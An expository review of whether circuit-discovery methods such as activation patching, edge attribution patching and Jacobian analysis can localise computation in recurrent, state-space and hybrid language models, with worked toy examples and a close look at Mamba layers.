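# Whether circuit-level interpretability can localise computation in recurrent and state-space AI models

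## Circuits, localisation and networks with feedback

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are sets of parts and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers developed the main methods on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, in which information passes once from the first layer to the last. Other networks feed their own state back into themselves. Given enough steps, almost any part of such a network may influence almost any other, and it is an open question whether claims that a particular part does a particular job still hold for these networks.

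*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes three steps for reverse engineering a network: split it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Splitting is already hard in transformers because single neurons and attention heads, the units that move information between words, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Feedback adds another difficulty because a part's input depends partly on its own earlier output.

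### Recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Let $x_t$ be the item at step $t$ (in a language model, a token, meaning a word or a piece of one) and let $h_t$ be the hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. Then

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $f$ is the same function, with the same weights, at every step. Whatever the network will need later from the fifth token has to survive in $h_5$, $h_6$ and so on, mixed in with everything else the state holds.

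A state-space model (SSM) is a recurrent model whose update is linear in the previous state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ sets how much of the old state persists, and $B_t$ sets how the new input enters. In the simplest versions both are constant. In Mamba, the best-known SSM for language, they depend on the current input, which lets a layer retain some information and drop the rest. A Mamba layer has other components around this update, including a short convolution that mixes each token with the few just before it. The state update is linear, but the full model is not, because it stacks many layers with nonlinear operations between them.

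A transformer has no hidden state of this kind. Its attention heads look back at earlier tokens directly, and its other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Both read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. If $r_0$ stands for the initial encoding of a token, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add, then, leaving normalisation aside, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

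$$r_\ell = r_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute much of transformers' suitability for mechanistic analysis to this sum, because it lets researchers treat the computation as separate contributions from separate components. Each component also acts only once per token, on what the layers below it have produced. A transformer that generates text does read its own words back in, but through visible tokens rather than a hidden vector. Mamba models also have a residual stream, which runs up through the layers, but their feedback runs along the text, from one token to the next within each layer.

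### Where language models use recurrence

Recurrence became unpopular in language modelling when transformers arrived, but it has returned in hybrid models. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which several more efficient layers, often state-space ones, sit between a smaller number of full-attention layers. Developers use this pattern because attention has to keep a record of every earlier token, while a recurrent state stays the same size. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced a family of such hybrids. The largest, which the company describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 108 layers and 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. It shares its design with the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, which interleaves attention with Mamba-2 layers, as *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) notes. NVIDIA reports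 1.6 to 5.9 times the throughput of three rival open models on long outputs, though it ran its own model on different software from the others. Moonshot's launch post, Kimi (2026), presents Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters built on a recurrent mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use KDA, and K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps all 69. Recurrence can also run over depth instead of time, in models that loop the same layers several times before producing a token. Zamba does this in part, by reusing one attention module at several depths of a Mamba model.

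KDA carries the name of attention but behaves like an SSM. In place of a comparison between each new token and every earlier one, it keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains. The memory is a matrix $W$ that maps keys (cues for looking something up) to values (the content filed under them). At token $i$ the layer fades the old memory at a separate rate for each key dimension, reads out what the faded memory holds for the current key $\kappa_i$, and corrects it by a fraction $\beta_i$ of the error. In the notation of *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), slightly simplified,

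$$W_i = W_{i-1}D_i + \beta_i\,(v_i - W_{i-1}D_i\,\kappa_i)\,\kappa_i^{\top},$$

where $D_i$ holds the fading rates and $v_i$ is the value to store. Every term either contains $W_{i-1}$ once or does not contain it at all, so the update is linear in the previous state, with coefficients that depend on the input. Methods that work on Mamba's state therefore have some chance of working on KDA's. In all of these hybrids, though, information has at least two routes from an early token to a late one, through a recurrent state or through attention, and a circuit may use both.

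### Circuits and the experiments that test them

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. The nodes are components, such as layers or heads, and the edges are the flows of information between them. Their definition requires the graph to be acyclic, meaning that no path along the edges returns to its starting point. A recurrent network has such paths, so researchers usually unroll it by drawing a separate copy of each component for every time step.

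To say that a circuit performs a computation is a causal claim, so testing it requires intervening on the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an example in which a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which components process the landmark, a researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the numbers that its components output. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the Louvre run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for every component maps where the information is. This procedure is called activation patching, though other papers call it resample ablation or interchange intervention.

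Plain ablation is less precise than patching. It sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks what breaks. But the component may also carry the fact that the sentence is English, or that it states a location, and ablation destroys all of this at once. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. If the patched activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same experiment finds where the model represents the language. Every patching result is therefore relative to a particular pair of prompts, or set of pairs, and can't show how the model handles whatever the prompts have in common.

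Patching every connection in a large model one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. For a connection $e$ that carries activation $h_e$, and a performance measure $M$ such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", the estimate is

$$s_e \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}\cdot\left(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right),$$

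with "clean" for the run whose behaviour needs explaining and "corrupt" for the altered one. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply every term. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, and it can go badly wrong where the network is strongly nonlinear or where components interact.

Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the two tests can give different results. If a component C switches on only when A and B are both on, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A does no harm because B still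 switches C on. Transformers contain similar redundancy. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, "backup" heads that were previously inactive take over part of their function, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A researcher who ran only the ablation would greatly underestimate the original head's importance.

Sufficiency tests can also mislead, especially in recurrent networks. Restoring a late component can restore the behaviour even if that component contributed little itself, because it already carries the results of earlier computation. In the extreme case, a purely recurrent model has just read "The Colosseum", and its entire state is replaced with the state from a run on "The Louvre". The model will then behave exactly as if it had read "The Louvre", because the state is its only record of the past. This patch is fully sufficient but reveals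 nothing about how the model works, so only patches of *part* of the state are informative.

The usual measure for a whole circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when a researcher ablates everything outside it. If the full model scores Rome four points above Paris, the circuit alone scores it three points above, and the model with everything ablated scores the two equally, the circuit is 75% faithful on that prompt. Some researchers reserve "faithful" for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They cite no particular study for that range, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb, and the literature it comes from is overwhelmingly about transformers.

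### Three things "localise" can mean

Localising a function means assigning it to a particular place in the network and supporting that assignment with interventions. A network that runs through time has three kinds of place.

A function can be localised to a component, such as a layer, convolution or unit, or to a time step, as when a model retrieves a name only on reading the question mark. In transformers, researchers routinely determine both at once. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, index each patch by layer and token position. The distinction is sharper in a recurrent network, because the same component, with the same weights, acts at every step and may do different work at different steps.

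A function can also belong to a direction in the state, a weighted combination of many units that behaves as a single variable. Researchers read the variable by projecting the state onto the direction, and change it by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts this way. Its strong form, that all concepts are represented this way, has well-documented counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. They also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only place where the network represents it.

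A localisation claim can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. For example, a recurrent network of 500 units might track how many brackets are open in a piece of code, with every unit contributing a little to the count and the count lying along one direction of the state. If pushing the state along that direction made the network close one bracket too many, as predicted, the count would be localised to a direction. It would not be localised to a single unit, because ablating any one would change almost nothing, or to a single time step, because the count matters from the first bracket to the last. Another model may rely on one particular layer for recall at every token of a long text, so that recall can be localised to a component but not to a time step. When two research groups disagree about whether a recurrent network "has" a circuit, it helps to check first whether they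 mean the same kind of location.

Older work on recurrent networks looked at both single units and directions in the hidden state. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden state of a small network through a sentence along its principal components, the directions in which the state varies most. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Both findings came from observing the networks, which doesn't show whether a unit that tracks brackets helps to close them.

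An approach from the 1990s shows that a mechanistic explanation of a recurrent network need not be a circuit. C. Lee Giles and colleagues in 1992, and Christian Omlin and Giles in 1996, sorted a network's hidden states into a small number of groups and recorded which group followed which after each input symbol. The result is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table of transitions between them. For a network that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s, two states are enough, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 switches between them. An automaton can describe exactly what the network computes without assigning a function to any unit or layer, and its states are regions of the space that $h_t$ moves through. The approach suits tasks with a few discrete states but becomes unwieldy when the network has to keep track of many things at once.

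### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that circuit-level methods can localise computation in networks with feedback after small changes. On any finite input, an unrolled recurrent network is an acyclic graph, and the state-space models now in use have updates that are linear in the state and residual streams like those of transformers. Researchers have already applied several transformer techniques to Mamba and to RWKV, another recurrent language model, with what Barez and colleagues call varying success. Their survey lists as open questions how recurrent states store and update information, and how to trace a cause through successive updates. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose present state determines their next one, suggests the opposite expectation. On this view, if every variable's next value depends on the current values of all the others, feedback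 spreads each function over the whole system, and any division into parts with separate functions is imposed by the researcher. Experiments could help distinguish the two views. If the methods transfer, small sets of components should prove both necessary and sufficient, and should remain so on new inputs and at longer sequence lengths. If feedback spreads each function over the whole system, small sets should fail at least one of these tests, and faithfulness should rise only as the "circuit" grows towards the full network. Both views could also be partly right, if functions can be localised to directions in activation space but not to individual components.

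## Turning a feedback loop into a graph

Circuit discovery assumes a graph without cycles because its experiments depend on a fixed order of events. Patching a component normally changes only the components downstream of it. A component in a loop is downstream of itself, so patching it also changes the inputs it will receive later. Search algorithms need a fixed order too. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a standard algorithm, starts at the model's output and works backwards, deleting each connection whose removal makes little difference. In a loop, it would keep returning to components it had already processed.

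### One copy per time step

Unrolling removes the loop by treating a unit at each time step as a separate node, so unit 7 becomes unit 7 at step 1, unit 7 at step 2 and so on. A recurrent connection from unit 7 to unit 12 becomes a series of edges, each running from unit 7 at one step to unit 12 at the next. No path can return to its start, since no edge leads back in time. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues describe the result in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* as a deep network whose layers are time steps and all share the same weights. The unrolled network computes exactly what the original computes on the same input.

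The price is size. Suppose a network has $N$ components, $E_w$ connections that act within a step and $E_r$ that run from one step to the next. Over $T$ steps it becomes a graph with

$$NT \text{ nodes} \quad\text{and}\quad T E_w + (T-1)E_r \text{ edges}.$$

A fully connected network of 100 units has 10,000 recurrent connections. Unrolled over 50 steps, it has 5,000 nodes and 490,000 edges, although it still has only 10,000 weights. ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, and each pass runs through all 50 steps. The number of attention edges grows faster, with the square of the text's length, because a head can read from every earlier position. A hybrid model has both recurrent and attention edges.

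In a recurrent network, each component's copy at one token feeds its copy at the next, and most of the difficulties below come from this. Transformers also have copies of each component, because they apply the same weights at every position, but an attention head at the fifth token doesn't feed the same head at the sixth.

Unrolling also works for models that loop over depth. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, treat each pass through a layer as a separate node, so Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times, becomes a stack of 192 nodes. They had to modify the usual software because a standard activation recorder keeps only the last pass through each layer. The recorder raises no error, so a researcher could easily mistake a finding about the final loop for one about the layer as a whole.

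### A loop of two variables

Two variables are enough to show how much depends on the time step. Let

$$a_t = x_t + 0.5\,b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = a_{t-1},$$

with both variables at zero before the start, an input of 1 at step 1, and inputs of 0 after that. The output is the value of $a$ at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

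The signal alternates between the two variables and halves each time it returns to $a$. Its route to the output is $a_1 \to b_2 \to a_3 \to b_4 \to a_5$.

Setting $b$ to zero at either step 2 or step 4 destroys the output, but setting it to zero at step 3 changes nothing. Its value at step 3 is already zero, but no other value would change the output either, because $b_3$ affects $a$ at steps 4 and 6 but never at step 5. Whether the output depends on $b$ is therefore a well-posed question only when the step is specified.

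Now suppose the researcher zeroes $b_2$ again but holds $b_4$ at its normal value of 0.5. The output keeps its normal value of 0.25. The *total effect* of $b_2$, the change in the output when all later values can respond, is 0.25. Its *direct effect*, the change when the researcher holds the intermediate value fixed, is zero. In causal mediation analysis, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents as the main framework for circuit discovery, $b_4$ is a mediator, an intermediate element through which an earlier one affects the outcome. Together, the two effects show that the output depends on $b_2$ only through $b_4$.

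In a purely recurrent network, earlier components affect later output only through the complete state at each step in between. If the researcher freezes that complete state, the direct effect of every earlier component on the later output is zero, whatever the network does. Freezing only part of a later state is more informative. In the example, after $b_2$ is ablated, holding $a_4$ at its normal value does not restore the output, but holding $b_4$ at its normal value restores it fully, so at step 4 the signal is in $b$ alone. Path patching applies the same logic to larger networks by changing what a component sends along one route and leaving its other routes unchanged.

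### Merging the copies again

Few researchers want 50 separate results for one component, so they usually merge the copies. They either add up the component's scores over all steps or make one decision about a connection and apply it at every step.

Summing scores over time steps gives the wrong total even in the two-variable loop. With zero as the corrupted value, edge attribution patching's formula, applied to the values of $b$, gives 0.25 to $b_2$, 0.25 to $b_4$ and zero to the other copies. Each score is exact because the system is linear. But their sum is 0.5, twice the entire output, whereas zeroing $b$ at every step lowers the output by only 0.25. The signal passes through $b$ twice, and the sum counts it both times. The input at step 1 is equally necessary but scores only 0.25, because the signal enters once. Summed scores will tend to favour components in loops, and this bias grows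 with the number of times a signal goes round.

Merging causes two further problems that don't require a loop. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both in GPT-2 small, a transformer, on indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". First, if a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can add up to almost zero. They ranked all connections once by adding signed scores across positions and once by adding absolute values, and 17.1% of the top 1% differed between the two rankings. As a control, they compared rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data, which differed by 3.9%. Second, a connection with a weak effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.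 Ranking by the largest score instead of the sum changed 17.5% of the top 1%, against 3.6% for the control.

Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores every connection at every position. On a second task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, it found circuits that were about as faithful as the merged ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. These results come from a transformer, but positions in a text are time steps to a recurrent model, and nothing about recurrence would make opposite signs less likely. The Mamba study describes the summed form of the method and also adapts the positional form to its recurrent model. Many studies still merge positions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five transformers without distinguishing positions, so they make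 no claim about specialisation at particular tokens.

There is still a good case for merging at some point, because a circuit drawn on five steps doesn't cover a sixth, and a list of 490,000 edges explains little. In the two-variable loop, the useful description is that $a$ can depend on $b$ only at steps that precede it by an odd number. This rule holds for a sequence of any length. Bauer and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect such rules, since it predicts that weight sharing can push a trained recurrent network towards representations that stay coherent over time.

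The rules are harder to find in text because the same step number means different things in different sentences. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of roles such as "subject" that each example fills with one or more tokens, so that "war" in one sentence lines up with "Black Plague" in another. They add up scores within each role and keep the roles separate. Many laboratory tasks for recurrent networks avoid the problem because every trial can follow the same timetable.

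### Choosing an intervention

An experimenter who ablates or patches a recurrent network has to decide how long the intervention lasts, how much of the state it covers, and whether later states can change in response. Studies that make these decisions differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same network. The term "activation patching" is also ambiguous. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that researchers have used it for swapping in values from another run, for ablation, and for arbitrary transformations of an activation.

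Intervening at one step shows most precisely when a component matters, but it can miss a function that the network keeps restoring. Suppose two units both store a 1, and each resets itself at every step to the larger of the two stored values. Zeroing one at step 3 does no lasting harm, because it recovers the 1 from its partner at step 4. Wang and Reid report that each loop of Ouro similarly tends to reconstruct the content that the researcher has removed, so an intervention has to continue through all the remaining loops to have its effect. In Huginn, another looped model, they found by contrast that intervening in the last usable stretch alone worked exactly as well as intervening throughout. A one-step experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle.

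Longer windows overcome repair but reduce resolution in time. In the two-variable loop, every window of two consecutive steps up to the output includes step 2 or step 4, so ablating $b$ in any of them destroys the output, and the results no longer show the alternation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports a similar effect in transformers, where the window covers neighbouring layers instead of time steps. Restoring several layers together made a function look more sharply localised than restoring them one at a time and adding the effects. If the window covers every step, ablating a connection amounts to deleting its weight, which tests whether the network uses the connection but not when.

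Replacing the whole state with one from another run can show *when* information is present but, as in the Louvre example, not which part of the state holds it. The patch does nothing before the two inputs diverge, because the states are identical. After that, it transfers everything the network has retained of the difference. It stops affecting the answer once the network has discarded the information or, in a hybrid, moved it outside the patched state. If the two-variable loop receives a state from a run with an input of 2, the output becomes 0.5 whether the patch comes at step 1, 2, 3 or 4. The signal's movement between $a$ and $b$ shows up only when they are patched separately.

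Patching units separately can also fail if a memory has a backup, as some attention heads do, and the researcher then has to ablate both copies together. Testing every subset of 100 units would take $2^{100}$ experiments, so researchers decide in advance which groups to try, such as layers, cell types or directions. Some choose a much narrower target. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) replaces what a single token writes into a recurrent language model's state with a simplified substitute, then lets the forward pass continue.

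Researchers usually let later states respond to an intervention, which measures its total effect. Freezing some of those states isolates a route, but it can also create combinations that the network never produces on its own. In the example, $b_2 = 0$ never occurs together with $b_4 = 0.5$ unless some other input supplies the missing signal. Unnatural values can affect results even in transformers. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts about facts in two ways, by adding random noise to the subject's encoding and by substituting another subject. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as substitution did at the layers that supposedly store facts. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range. A recurrent network passes an abnormal value through the same function at every later step, so the distortion may well accumulate. Values from a real run on another input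 are therefore safer.

### The Jacobian and its limits

With hundreds of thousands of edges, most researchers will want to estimate effects from gradients before they test any of them directly. In a recurrent network the gradient over time is a product of Jacobians. The Jacobian $J_t$ is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each state variable at step $t-1$ on every state variable at step $t$. The effect of a small change over many steps is then

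$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_s} = J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{s+1}.$$

A single Jacobian is also a map of momentary connectivity. In a common type of network, $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$, the effective connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is

$$(J_t)_{ij} = (1 - h_{t,i}^2)\,W_{ij}.$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is fixed, but the factor in front of it changes with the receiving unit's activation. A unit with an activation near 0 responds at full strength, while one at 0.99 responds at about 2% of that. One unit may therefore have almost no effect on another at a given moment, even if the weight between them is large.

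*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes a network of 100 units that had to remember three binary values, each set by input pulses. For each of the eight possible memories, the researchers calculated how strongly the six possible pulses would drive the main directions of the network's state. Essentially only the pulses that would flip a stored value had any effect. A pulse that sets a value to 1 therefore has a working connection to the memory when the opposite value is stored, but practically none when the value is already 1.

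State dependence is also why gradient estimates can fail badly over many steps. Take a single memory unit with $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ and no further input. It stays at 0.995 or 0 if it starts there, so zeroing it at step 1 completely erases the memory at step 5. But at 0.995 each step multiplies a small change by only about 0.03, which leaves less than one part in a million after four steps. The gradient estimate understates the ablation's effect by a factor of about a million because the unit is good at correcting small disturbances. Reliable memories generally have this property, so gradients may underestimate the importance of the components that store information most securely.

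*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) warns that the linear approximation in edge attribution patching is likely to lead to suboptimal circuits, even in a network with no feedback over time. The Mamba study describes one remedy, which is to apply the patch at several partial strengths and average the gradients. For the memory unit, these strengths would need to be very closely spaced, because more than 95% of the change in the output happens in the first 3% of the way from 0 to 0.995. A handful of evenly spaced points would miss that change or greatly overestimate it.

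Length alone does not cause the problem. In the two-variable loop the gradient is exact over any number of steps, and the same holds for a state-space layer's own state once its inputs are fixed, because the update is linear. Where the effect of an early state fades in such a layer, the gradient correctly fades with it. Gradients can also be useful in nonlinear networks when the intended change is small. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, a study of recurrent networks fitted to recordings of neural activity, argues from theory and simulations that a fitted network's gradients can guide very small perturbations of the recorded circuit.

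Averaging Jacobians over many inputs can also hide an early state's effect on individual prompts. Wang and Reid found that the average Jacobian in Ouro had a strength of about 1 over short distances but only 0.13 to 0.3 beyond one loop, because the direction of the response varied between prompts and the differences cancelled out. An ordinary transformer showed a similar decline over a comparable distance.

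### Time-resolved circuit discovery

One method combines windowed ablation with Jacobians to find circuits that change during a task. It was introduced in *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025) and expanded in *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (ICML 2026). The ablations switch neurons off for a limited time to identify which ones are necessary for the task during that window. The Jacobians, computed along the hidden state's actual path, show how the effective connections between neurons change from step to step. Researchers more often linearise a recurrent network around its fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged, as in *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*. Following the whole path also covers periods when the network is moving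 between states.

Ablation and the Jacobian make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Ablation makes a large change, so it can detect a memory that resists small changes and that a gradient would miss, but it doesn't reveal the route by which a neuron acts. The Jacobian suggests routes, though only for small changes. Confirming a route would take a further experiment on the connections, and neither abstract mentions one.

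The workshop version first tried the method on tasks with known mechanisms. One was a ring attractor, a network whose neurons form a circle and sustain a local bump of activity. The bump's position stores a value such as a direction. The method recovered the neurons responsible for holding the bump still, moving it smoothly and making it jump. This is a sensible test of time resolution, because different neurons matter as the bump moves, and an average over a full trip around the ring would make them all look about equally important. In the second task, the network had to infer the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, a process that switches between unobserved states and emits observable signals. The circuits matched the full network's decoding performance and held up under noise, but this result is harder to interpret without a comparison to random sets of neurons of the same size. If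 decoding means reading the answer from the circuit's activity, a random set might also do well, provided the information is widespread enough.

The most interesting result for localisation comes from a context-dependent flip-flop task, in which a network holds a binary value until an input changes it, and the correct response also depends on context. The networks obeyed Dale's law, so each neuron's outgoing connections were either all excitatory or all inhibitory. The method identified separate circuits for memory, switching and context gating. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuit, while the switching circuit used inhibitory neurons during the transition. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable and the gating circuit reconfigured. If this holds up, it is evidence that feedback does not spread every function over the whole system, at least in small trained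 networks that obey Dale's law.

The ICML version reports that the method recovers known circuits with high precision and is more robust than selecting neurons by correlation. Independent work makes the robustness claim plausible. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* used perturbations of recurrent networks to show that methods which ignore causal interactions tend to pick out activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The precision claim is harder to judge because neither abstract gives figures for precision, circuit size or window length. Recovering a planted mechanism is also a fairly easy test. *FlyHack* (2026) instead scores circuit discovery in a recurrent model of the fly's visual system against the effects of intervening on each component one at a time.

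*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* also applies the method to anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset, a set of recordings from mice performing a visual task. The method identified a role for VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cell, in processing unexpected stimuli, and found causal contributions at particular times that static analyses missed. Further experiments suggested that the VIP neurons' own timing drives how the network forms prediction errors, which are signals that an input differs from the expected one. All of these interventions were on artificial networks, so the role of real VIP neurons remains a hypothesis until someone silences them in a mouse during the same time windows.

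## Tracing information through a state-space layer

Information is easier to trace through a state-space layer than through most recurrent networks, because the layer's update is linear in its previous state. For any one input, a researcher can split the update's output exactly into contributions from each token so far. The nonlinear operations around the update limit what researchers can learn about the whole model from that split.

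### One Mamba layer in order

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced a layer that applies six operations to each token's vector in the residual stream:

1. The input projection turns the vector into two longer ones. One goes along the main path, where each of its entries is a channel, and the other supplies the gate in step 5.
2. The short convolution replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of its values at this token and the few before it, then applies a nonlinear function called SiLU. The result for one channel is $x_t$.
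3. The state update is $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$. Each channel has its own small state $h_t$.
4. The readout, $y_t = C_t h_t$, turns each channel's state into a single number.
5. The gate multiplies each $y_t$ by a number that depends only on the current token's vector.
6. The output projection maps the result back to the original length, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

Only the convolution and the state update move information between tokens. The layer computes the update's coefficients from the convolved values at the current token. These values give it a positive step size $\Delta_t$ and two vectors, $\hat B_t$ and $C_t$, and it then sets

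$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t \hat B_t.$$

The matrix $A$ is learned and diagonal, with negative entries, so each number in the state decays at its own rate without mixing with the others. For an entry of $-1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value and adds little of the new one, while a step size of 3 keeps only 5% and adds much more. The layer can therefore retain a name by using small step sizes for the filler words that follow it.

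Gu and Dao compared state-space layers with fixed and input-dependent coefficients on selective copying, which requires a model to reproduce certain tokens scattered irregularly among irrelevant ones. In an architecture without gates, the layer with fixed coefficients reached 18.3% accuracy and the one with input-dependent coefficients reached 97.0%.

### Each token's share of the output

Suppose the state is zero before the first token. Then $h_1 = B_1x_1$, and the next two states are

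$$h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2, \qquad h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by a new $A$ and adds one new term. Applying the readout gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,s}\,x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s,$$

where the product in brackets drops out when $s = t$. Token $s$ contributes $\alpha_{t,s}x_s$ to the output at token $t$.

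For a scalar example, let $B = C = 1$ throughout, with inputs $x = (2, 1, 3)$, $A_2 = 0.5$ and $A_3 = 0.8$. The weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ form a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each source:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \\ 4.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last output, 4.6, is the sum of 0.8 from token 1, 0.8 from token 2 and 3 from token 3. Setting the weight of 0.4 to zero removes token 1's contribution to token 3's output, leaving 3.8.

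An attention head in a transformer also computes a weighted sum over earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the text. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) therefore treats $\alpha$ as a hidden attention matrix. In this reading, $C_t$ corresponds to the query (the information sought at the current token), $B_s$ to the key (what the query is matched against at the earlier token) and $x_s$ to the value that gets copied.

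Mamba's weights differ from transformer attention weights, which a softmax makes positive and scales so that each row adds up to 1. The last row here adds up to 2.2, and in a real layer some weights can be negative. Mamba's weights also include the factor $A_t\cdots A_{s+1}$, so every token in between affects how much of an early token survives.

Mamba also has far more of these matrices than a transformer, because every channel has its own. In the small vision models that Ali and colleagues compare, a Mamba layer has 384 channels and a transformer layer has three heads. To draw a single map of which tokens matter, they average the matrices over channels and multiply the averages across layers. Averaging can hide a token's influence when channels give it weights of opposite sign, much as merging positions can in circuit discovery. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) argue that earlier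 work on Mamba did not explicitly separate the contributions of individual tokens. They propose their own decomposition and test it on translation, copying and retrieval.

Mamba-2 resembles attention more closely. It groups channels into heads that share their coefficients, so one matrix of weights serves a whole head. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, derives a formal duality between state-space models and variants of attention. The same layer can run either as a recurrence or as a multiplication by this matrix.

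### Where the exactness ends

The split holds for the coefficients the layer used, which depend on the input. In the scalar example, the layer computed $A_3 = 0.8$ from its values at token 3. In a deep model, those values already reflect token 1 because earlier layers have passed its information along. If the text had lacked token 1, $A_3$ might have been 0.6, and the last output would have been 3.6 instead of 3.8. Knockout measures the effect of removing one term while keeping every coefficient the same, which no real text would produce.

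Token 3 also affects the output through $A_3$, which reduces the existing state from 2 to 1.6. The split includes the 3 that token 3 adds but not the 0.4 it removes. Transformers have a similar limitation because their attention weights also depend on the input, but researchers still learn a good deal by blocking attention between tokens.

The short convolution is another problem. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba it covers four tokens, so information from token $k$ is present in $x_k$, $x_{k+1}$, $x_{k+2}$ and $x_{k+3}$. Removing the term for $x_k$ leaves the other three in place. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried this subtraction and found that the model could often still refer to the token. They could not simply subtract token $k$'s share of the other three terms as well, because the layer applies SiLU after the convolution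 mixes the tokens. SiLU turns an input of 1 into 0.73 but an input of 2 into 1.76, so when two tokens contribute 1 each, there is no unique way to divide the result between them.

### Where Mamba recalls facts

Factual recall is a good test of these methods because researchers had already studied it closely in transformers. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the largest original Mamba model, which has 64 layers, on prompts for 400 facts, such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", where the answer is "basketball". Replacing the subject with another, such as Pelé, lowers the probability of "basketball". They patched activations from the original run into the run with the new subject and measured what fraction of the lost probability each patch restored.

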